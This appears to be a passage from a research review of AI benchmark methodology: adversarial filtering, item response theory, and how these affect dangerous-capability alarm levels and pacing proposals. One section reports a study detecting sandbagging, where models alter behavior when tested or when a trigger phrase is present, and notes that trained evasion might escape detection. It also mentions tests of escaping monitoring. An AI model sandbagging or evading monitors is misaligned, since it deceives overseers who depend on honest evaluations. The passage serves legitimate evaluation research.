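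The evidence for human review is better, at least when reviewers can check the answers. In ARCH-B, two researchers rejected most of the questions that had survived the model filter. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues asked one outsider to choose between a true and a false answer for 100 questions, and the outsider disagreed with their key on 7% of them. A second outsider answered 250 questions using the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They then reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous. Answers to graduate-level physics questions are much harder to check, and faulty ones got through expert review. Reviewers with limited time should probably start with the items that every filter model failed.

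The usual response to stronger models is to renew tests periodically. Sung and colleagues provide good evidence that older tests need this. They recalculated AdvScore with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but then fell sharply, FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, and AdvQA's score declined least.

These results show that adversarial tests go out of date, but they don't show that another round of filtering is the best way to renew them. If the new filter models are among those the evaluator wants to compare, they will face the same penalty as the old ones. Ovcharov also suspects that each round will remove the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. If a builder replaces all the items at once, scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable, so it would be better to keep some of the old items to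 link the two versions.

Changing the format may work better than filtering again for shortcuts like those in the Ukrainian exam. Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the options from LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, without the questions. The options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so they mean nothing on their own. Both models scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, although nobody had filtered the questions against either model.

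## Whether item response theory fits language models and agents

Ovcharov's filter worked less well on models stronger than the one it was built on. IRT estimates also depend on which models supply the answers. IRT assumes that a single ability explains how well a test-taker does on a set of items, that answers are otherwise independent, and that an item is equally difficult for all test-takers of the same ability. The estimates are reliable only if enough varied test-takers have answered. Analysts can check all four conditions with data.

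### One ability or several

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this in detail with their eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They counted the response that each benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, as correct. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight abilities. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete marks to look for a few underlying quantities that would reproduce the correlations among those abilities.

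One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. The one-factor version fitted badly, and a standard fit index passed the usual threshold of 0.95 only with three factors. The three factors were labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

A single safety score can mislead when it combines benchmarks that reward opposite behavior. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on it correlated with those on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more tend to do better on the first two benchmarks and worse on the third. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels out part of what they measure. With 25 adaptively chosen items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced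 the models' ranking on that average with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging.

People who use IRT can reply that it doesn't require a single ability. A two-ability version is:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the item depends on each, and d is how easy the item is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted versions with one to four abilities to all the items at once. One ability was clearly too few. Two scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four. They conclude only that there are at least two. The larger versions had up to 25,000 parameters, estimated from the answers of 134 models.

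The formula also lets a high value of one ability make up for a low value of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes abilities that can compensate for each other in this way from those that can't. A coding agent has to find the right file and then understand it, so multiplying the probabilities of the two steps may describe its chance of success better. An agent with a 95% chance of finding the file and a 40% chance of understanding it would succeed 38% of the time, and better searching could raise that to at most 40%.

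On capability tests, a single ability explains models' answers much better in some subjects than in others. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined the results of 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In high school psychology, the main component explained 64% of the variance in answers, over 12 times as much as the next. In abstract algebra, it explained 26%, only 1.7 times as much as the next. *Zipbench* (2026), which uses IRT to shorten benchmarks, found more support for a single ability. Across 20 models and four benchmarks, stronger models generally solved the items that weaker ones solved, plus some more.

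A single ability score can fit benchmark results well even if it reflects more than one skill. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor in such analyses is often a stand-in for model size. One earlier study that Kearns describes found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in benchmark results across 591 models. The number of parameters explained 25% of the variation in that factor. If larger models are better at both recalling facts and using tools, the two skills will look like one until someone trains a model on only one of them. Lyu and colleagues did roughly this by training Qwen3-8B to use tools, which tripled its agentic gap without changing its size.

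Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which influence its benchmark scores. It does better than the usual factor model on measures of fit that favor simplicity. It also predicts results on new benchmarks more accurately than models based on size trends.

### Related questions and related models

IRT assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent once we know its ability. A model that has memorized part of seaborn may do unusually well on all of SWE-QA-Pro's questions about that library. IRT would treat those answers as independent evidence of general ability, so the estimated ability would look more precise than it is. Analysts can account for this by adding a term shared by all the questions about a repository.

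The test-takers should also be independent of one another, and language models often aren't. This matters more when a model's results barely change between runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran some models on Do-Not-Answer, one of their safety benchmarks, a median of only 2.8% of the marks changed, though 25% changed on TruthfulQA, which had a less stable automatic judge. A 50% chance of success in the formula may therefore mean that about half of the models at that ability nearly always pass the item and the others nearly always fail it.

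Models of similar ability can also differ on many items. Among the 134 models, 41 pairs had abilities too close to distinguish with a 40-item test on any of the benchmarks. The two models in each of these pairs still got different marks on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

Closely related models can share many of these peculiarities, as Yang and Chen's comparison of Qwen versions suggested, so testing another member of a family may add little new information about an item. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household or town give similar answers:

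effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between answers to an item from models in the same family, after allowing for ability. With 100 models in ten families of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of models is about 18. The true standard error of an item's difficulty would then be more than twice the estimate that treats the 100 models as unrelated.

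Of the 192 models in the safety study, 100 come from five developers, including 36 from Alibaba. Takayama and Shimizu also found family patterns on a test of government and politics. When they plotted each model's ability against the average probability it gave to the correct option, the models formed separate curved bands. One band consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral's.

Kearns gives other reasons to doubt that the available models are a sample from any stable population. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the models on the market change much faster than human abilities do. An ability of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the mean of the models the analyst happened to collect. This is harmless when the IRT formula is right, because changing the collection only moves the zero or changes the unit of the ability scale. But if some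 items are unusually hard for certain model families, adding models from those families also changes the relative difficulty of the items.

Fit statistics, which compare the answers with the fitted formula's predictions, can give analysts some warning of these problems. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. The predicted average score on each item was typically within 0.04 of the real one, and ranking models by ability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score. This is weak evidence for the assumptions, because the analyst sets each item's difficulty to match how often models passed it.

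They also say that IRT separates models whose scores are near the ceiling. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this range probably comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which turns small differences in score near the maximum into large differences in ability. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means one failure, so the highest ability estimates depend on very few answers.

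A more demanding check is to examine each model's pattern of answers. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to detect sandbagging, in which a model changes its behavior in response to signs that it is being tested. They told some models to be as cautious as possible and set the detector to flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on.

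When the instruction applied to every item, the detector flagged only 35% of runs, because a model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. A model trained to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

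### Choosing items by estimated discrimination

Choosing the most discriminating items is a common way to shorten a test, and it worked fairly well in the safety study. About ten adaptively chosen items, 97% to 99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Errors in the estimated scores were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

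Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also made a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The error was lower than with 25 random items, by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

Discrimination is difficult to estimate from this number of models. To test this, they split the models into two halves at random, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

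This is the same kind of problem as reusing a screening run, because some items rank highest only because they happened to separate the models in the sample. Suppose all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5. The 25 highest estimates would average about 2, but new estimates for the same items from a different group of models would average about 1. Because an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, the analyst would expect about four times as much information as these items provide.

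In small samples, an item's estimated discrimination can grow without limit. This happens when every model above some ability passes the item and every model below it fails, because a steeper curve then always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regularized the estimates by adding priors, which are assumptions about what values are plausible, so that an extreme estimate needs strong evidence. With these priors, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

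That is a large improvement, but at 68% the selected AdvBench items would give less than half the information expected of them. The split was also random, so each half probably included models closely related to those in the other. Keeping each model family in one half would better test how the items would perform on models from a new developer.

The Rasch model avoids the problem by giving all items the same discrimination, but this ignores real differences between items. A statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight safety benchmarks. But Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the Rasch model can still be better for choosing items. They ranked about 100 small language models on half of the items in a set of translated MMLU questions, and compared this with the ranking on all of the items. For language models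 left out of the calibration, the median rank correlation was 1.00 with items chosen by the Rasch model, 0.83 with the two-parameter model, 0.69 with the three-parameter model and about 0.7 with random items. On a translated mathematics test, all three item response models gave correlations of at least 0.95.

### Direct answering and agents on one scale

The agentic gap can be expressed as a difference in ability only if each item's difficulty relative to the other items is the same in direct answering and in the agentic condition. An item whose relative difficulty changes has differential item functioning, which means that test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes this as a sign that the item also depends on a trait the test isn't meant to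 measure.

An obscure constant is a good example. Suppose one question asks for the default timeout in a little-known library, and another asks why the library's designers split its cache into two parts. Few models remember the timeout, but an agent can find it by searching for "timeout". The design question is easier to guess, but the agent has to read and understand several files to do much better. Here is how a model with a direct-answering ability of 0 might do:

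| Question | Difficulty when answering directly | Direct (%) | Agent (%) | Agent, predicted from one ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout constant | 3 | 5 | 95 | 48 |
| Cache design | 1 | 27 | 40 | 87 |

The last column uses the agent's best-fitting ability, 2.91, on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question. It matches the average but puts the questions in the wrong order.

Filtering would therefore change the ability gap as well as the score gap. Deleting the items that the model passed in one direct run would leave 95% of the constants but only 73% of the design questions. The ability gap would grow from 2.91 to 3.25, even if it were measured with a fresh direct run.

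An evaluator could test for this problem by estimating the difficulties separately in each condition:

1. Have many models from different families answer every item in the unfiltered pool, both directly and as agents, with the same judge and scaffold.
2. Fit the Rasch model to the direct answers, and fit it again to the agents' answers.
3. Set the average difficulty of the items to zero in both conditions.
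4. For each item, subtract its direct difficulty from its agentic difficulty. If one scale fits both conditions, these shifts should be close to zero.
5. Estimate the standard errors by repeating the analysis on random samples of the model families, and allow for the number of items tested when deciding which shifts are significant.
6. Check whether the items with large shifts have something in common, such as asking for a single fact.

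Step 3 affects what the ability gap means. An evaluator can't tell from the marks whether tools made the models more able or made all the items easier by the same amount. Psychologists who compare two groups often solve this by assuming that some items, called anchor items, are equally difficult for both. If an evaluator used questions that tools can't help with as anchors, the ability gap would be zero by construction, and all the benefit of tools would appear as shifts in difficulty. Setting the average difficulties equal instead makes the gap an average benefit over the pool, so the pool has to represent the questions that the evaluator cares about.

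The test needs far more models than most agentic benchmarks have. When half the models pass an item, a Rasch difficulty estimated from 100 unrelated models has a standard error of about 0.2, so a shift of roughly 0.6 would stand out. With nine models, the number Lyu and colleagues tested without training them, the shift would have to be nearly 2 to stand out.

Dhar and colleagues made a similar comparison between languages. They had 102 models answer 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages, and 103 models answer 400 MMLU questions in seven. They estimated difficulties separately in each language and used the items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For the items that shifted, the chance of a correct answer changed by roughly 38 percentage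 points. Discrimination was even less stable across languages than difficulty.

Unlike translation, which is meant to leave a question the same, tools are meant to change what a model can do with it, so many items seem likely to shift between direct answering and the agentic condition too. Open-book exams should have a similar effect, since the book helps students more with a question about a date than with one that asks for an argument.

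Even the way a model gives its answer can affect its estimated ability. Takayama and Shimizu compared results for 22 models that appeared on both leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's written answer was correct. With the item properties held fixed, ability estimates tended to be higher for the written answers. Counting the most probable option as the model's answer removed much of the difference in average scores, but individual models still differed in both directions.

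If only a few items have large shifts, the ability gap is a reasonable summary once the evaluator removes those items or reports them separately. If many items do, reporting a gap for each kind of question would be better.

### Few models, and models better than all of them

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of items but results from only a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of fitting IRT models across 18,000 conditions, using simulated answers based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical with very large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few AI models or their abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

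Takayama and Shimizu found in their simulations that the error in estimated item properties fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again makes its scores less noisy but doesn't add a test-taker.

Their fractional-response framework gets more information from each model by using answer probabilities. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6, the framework records 0.6 instead of a right or wrong answer, and fits the usual two-parameter curve to these numbers. It also accepts models with only right-or-wrong marks. In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong marks reduced the uncertainty in item properties slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong marks. But adding models with right-or-wrong marks to 100 with probabilities made the estimates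 worse at first, because the method gives right-or-wrong marks the same weight as probabilities even though they are noisier.

Using the probability a model assigns to the correct option is less useful for agents. A model that reasons or uses tools before it answers doesn't have a single such probability, and many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. An evaluator could run the agent several times and use its success rate, but this costs much more than reading off a probability.

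New models that are better than all the calibration models are a further difficulty. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. First they calibrated the methods on a random three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. Then they calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30%. These are the average errors for some of the methods, in percentage points:

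| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

*tinyBenchmarks* introduced P-IRT and GP-IRT. P-IRT uses an IRT model to predict a new model's answers to the items it didn't take, and GP-IRT combines this prediction with a weighted average of the new model's results on the items it did take. For models similar to those used for calibration, GP-IRT with 50 items was as accurate as a simple average of 100 random items. For stronger models, it was slightly worse than a simple average of the same number of items. With 200 items, GP-IRT's error was 2.5 points, and the simple average's was 2.0.

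The IRT methods stayed much more accurate than regression, which predicts the full score directly from the answers to the 50 items. AIPW was the only method that beat the simple average for stronger models. It adjusts the average of a random sample using predictions based on other models' results, in a way that keeps bad predictions from biasing the estimate much.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result on seven datasets. When the new models didn't resemble the 30 calibration models, a random sample did better than GP-IRT and every other method except AIPW. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a method that draws many random subsets and keeps one that reproduces known scores well. Its advantage was largest with only a few calibration models, and the methods that learn from past answers improved as more became available.

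Defenders of IRT argue that it doesn't need to fit perfectly. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) says that IRT tolerates moderate violations of its assumptions, and that analysts can switch to a three-parameter or multidimensional version when necessary. However, some of the paper's evidence comes from data simulated with the two-parameter model, and that evidence only shows how well IRT works when the data follow its formula.

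The other common reply is to recalibrate regularly with new models. This should help, but it requires testing those models on many items that a shortened test would skip, and the first model to go beyond the old range will always arrive before the update. Evaluators can reduce the risk by including some randomly chosen items in every adaptive test. If a new model's score on those items is far from what its estimated ability predicts, they have a reason to run the full test.

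## What the choice means for dangerous-capability evaluations

A test is least reliable for models stronger than those used to calibrate it, which are the models developers most need to check before release. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone attack a computer network. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Test results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

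Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 under ASL-3, one of the safeguard levels in its framework. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with that decision but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right decision for Claude Opus 5.

Outsiders often can't check the tests behind these decisions, so if a developer filtered an internal test, readers might never find out. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

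### Level, tools and trend

Most alarm levels concern a model's absolute capability, meaning how much it can do with the tools it has. For instance, *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2.

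Developers may also want to know how much of that level comes from tools, so they can judge whether withholding the tools would be a useful safeguard. The agentic gap is the right measure for this. Safety frameworks more often discuss uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward an attack, with or without a model. Like the agentic gap, uplift is a difference between two conditions, so deleting the steps that novices managed without the model would inflate it in the same way.

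One way to avoid this is to fix the task beforehand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a program that trains models. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight. These results could not have influenced the choice of task, but a single task is weak evidence about other research.

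The trend across models matters for deciding whether to slow down. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before on the company's internal capability index. The reasons remain uncertain.

### An alarm level on filtered items

Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60% on a pool of tasks should trigger stronger safeguards. In the earlier 100-item example, the agent scored 65% on the pool, which would trigger them, but only 50% on the retained set, which would not. Filtering therefore understated what the agent could do. It also overstated how much of that capability depended on tools, whose apparent contribution doubled from 25 percentage points to 50.

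Together, these errors could be worse than either alone. A developer who saw only the filtered results might conclude that the model was below the alarm level and that removing its tools would make it harmless, since its direct score was zero. On the full pool, however, it scored 40% without tools.

The developer could convert the alarm level, using the share of items retained (r) and the agent's score on the deleted items (D):

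retained alarm level = (pool alarm level − (1 − r) × D) / r

The agent passed 35 of the 40 deleted items, so D is 87.5% and the converted alarm level is about 42%. For an agent that passed all 40, the alarm level would be 33%. Because the conversion varies by model, the developer would have to test each new model on at least a sample of the deleted items.

Setting the alarm level on the retained set from the start is simpler. If security experts read the 60 retained tasks and decide that an agent able to do half of them is dangerous, then an agent that scores 50% has reached the alarm level, however many easier tasks the builder deleted. This works only if the experts base the level on what the tasks involve and the tasks stay the same. If the builder deletes the tasks each new model can do and adds harder ones, scores could stay near 50% while the models become much more capable. A filter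 model may also score lower on the retained set than an equally capable model with different weaknesses, so it could stay below the alarm level when the other model reaches it.

Even then, the retained set may leave out easy tasks that matter. In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete the attack in about 52% of attempts, if the steps are independent and it can't retry. At 99.5% per step, it would complete 85%. A filter that deletes every step the model passes once would hide this difference.

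Filtering can also distort the trend. Suppose each new model is one unit more able than the last on the Rasch scale. The pool has equal numbers of items with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and the filter keeps only the hardest:

| Model's ability | Score on the pool (%) | Score on the hardest items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 65 | 27 |
| 4 | 79 | 50 |

On the full pool, each model scores 14 or 15 points higher than the one before. On the filtered test, which keeps only the hardest items, the gains are 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, so progress looks like it is accelerating even though ability rises steadily. The filtered test would give false reassurance early in the series and could cause undue alarm later.

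### Removing shortcuts from WMDP

The filtered score is sometimes better. WMDP (Li et al., 2024) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers also use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that models could answer many of the 1,273 biology questions from the options alone. Removing these left 868 questions.

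This can change a score a lot. A model that knew nothing about the subject, but could spot the right option in all 405 removed questions and guessed on the rest, would score 49% on the full set and 25% on the cleaned one. O'Brien and colleagues were studying whether filtering hazardous material out of training data keeps a model from learning it. On the full set, a model that hadn't learned the material but could spot those answers might still look as if it had learned a lot.

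But the removed questions may also measure real knowledge. Results on the Ukrainian law exam suggested that a strong model can sometimes recognize the right option because it knows the subject. Reporting scores on both the full and filtered tests is therefore safer, and any alarm level set on the full test needs to be reset for the filtered one.

Filtering out items that models answer from memory makes sense in a test of reading code, but could be a mistake in a test of hazardous knowledge. A model that can recall a dangerous procedure is at least as worrying as one that has to look it up. Builders of safety tests should delete items that models answer through clues in the wording, but keep those they answer from memory.

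### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems by ordering tasks according to how long people take. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise, then used those times to describe which tasks AI models can do. The chance of success follows a logistic curve:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

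Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. The formula resembles the two-parameter IRT formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by task.

The effect of filtering depends on how the builder chooses which tasks to delete. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of about 0.7, so it passes 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Deleting every task shorter than an hour wouldn't change the horizon if the formula is right, because the curve for the remaining tasks would be the same. But if the builder deleted, at each length, half of the tasks the model had passed, its success rate on two-hour tasks would fall to 50%, and its horizon would halve to two hours.

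Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in METR's November 2026 update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of these tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. At that rate, a filter that halved a model's measured time horizon would make the model look about 3.6 months less advanced than it is.

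METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America, its staff didn't think any of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can check doesn't imply that a model can do equally long research projects.

Human time and IRT difficulty are closely related. In separate work from the Japanese medical benchmark, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a task's IRT difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, as Ge and colleagues describe. In symbols, with u and v as constants:

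b = u + v × log t

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability θ equals the task's difficulty b, so its horizon is exp((θ − u)/v). Once evaluators know u and v, they can estimate a horizon from models' responses without timing people on every task.

A straight line may not fit the whole range, though, because Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. An evaluator could mistake a jump in time horizon across that stretch for a sudden advance in ability. Flexible curves that allow for the flat stretch predicted models' results better than a straight line. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks.

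### CWE-bench

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test here that puts tasks and agents on one scale. It measures defense, which makes it a useful comparison for tests of attack. In each of its 250 tasks, an agent works on a real code repository where the researchers have inserted security flaws. The agent gets a description of the system and the threats it faces, but isn't told what or where the flaws are. A repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' exploits and leaves the software working.

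Each of eleven agents attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, followed by Muse Wonder at 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 64.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to these results, and it ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates. A Rasch model always does this when every agent attempts the same tasks equally often, because an agent's estimated ability then depends only on its total number of passes.

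The Rasch model also places tasks on the same scale as the agents' abilities. It gives agents in the top tier a 77% chance of success on a task of median difficulty, compared with 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. It estimates that 66 tasks, with an interval of 48 to 78, have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability. A threshold could be based on these tasks, for example as the point at which an agent has better than even odds of success on most of them.

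The published results also show how much filtering could lower a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 132 tasks on all four attempts. If the builders had deleted those as too easy, its success rate would have been about 30% on the remaining 118, less than half the published figure. A developer with an alarm level of 60% would then have seen no cause for concern.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 6.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on single attempts but slightly ahead with four, at 73.6% to 72.8%. If an attacker can retry easily, a limit based on single attempts could understate the danger.

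Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because of a safety filter. This scoring is reasonable for judging a product that defenders can buy, but an evaluation of misuse needs to measure what the model could do if someone got around the refusals.

### Anthropic's proposal for pacing

Anthropic's latest proposal for deciding when to slow AI development relies partly on a scale of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the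 frontier*, calls this loss an excellent research tool but argues it has drawbacks as a basis for limits.

His main evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for putting many benchmarks on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic introduced its version in the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. Here is how four OpenAI models compare, from figures in Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

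| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction, but a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of how well models can escape monitoring and an estimate of AI's contribution to the pace of AI research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. It also reports his argument that an index is harder to game than loss, because a developer could worsen its model's loss at almost no commercial cost but could lower its index score only by making its product worse or lying.

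Filtering a benchmark distorts an index like this less than it distorts a percentage score. If a builder removes the easy items from one benchmark, models do worse on it than their other results predict, and the fit mainly raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty. The models' capability estimates should barely change if enough models have also been tested on other benchmarks. But the index can't correct for errors specific to the filter model.

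A limit on the index is also harder to interpret than one on a set of tasks. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the original ECI, says that the index's absolute values are useful only for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the ECI and 174.6 on the AECI, so it would exceed a limit of 170 on the AECI but not on the ECI. Any agreement between labs would have to specify the version of the index and tie the limit to something concrete, such as the score of a named model.

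Another option is to convert the index into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues found a fairly strong relationship on their scale (R² = 0.85), where C is a model's capability:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Converting the score to a time horizon makes it easier to interpret but magnifies errors. An error of 0.2 in C, less than a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, roughly doubles or halves the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and found that the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work. So an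 index may track which models are stronger without showing developers what those models can do outside benchmarks.

### Few hard tasks, changing scaffolds and hidden skills

Common scales are weakest among the hardest tasks, where safety decisions need them most. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for long tasks were more often guesses. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

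A small example shows why the intervals get so wide. If a model passes five of ten long tasks of equal length, the standard error of its success rate is about 16 points. With a β of 0.7, the 95% interval for its horizon would run from less than a third of the estimate to about three and a half times it. A developer whose alarm level fell in that range couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it. METR has since added longer tasks, but at the current pace of progress, models could soon outgrow these too.

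Difficulty is also hard to estimate when few models succeed, as Ho and colleagues found with new benchmarks. Every agent failed the same 20 tasks on CWE-bench, so the results can't show which of these the next model is likely to solve. Filtering out easy items gives a test more hard items only if the builder replaces the deleted items with new hard ones.

Differences in scaffolds complicate comparisons over time. The agents in CWE-bench ran in four different scaffolds. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude models used the best internal settings and OpenAI's models used publicly available ones, according to 凤凰网. For an alarm level, evaluators should use the best scaffold they can find, since an attacker might do the same. For a trend, they need the same scaffold throughout, or a better scaffold will look like a better model. One score can't serve both purposes, so evaluators need to run both versions,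 which takes more compute.

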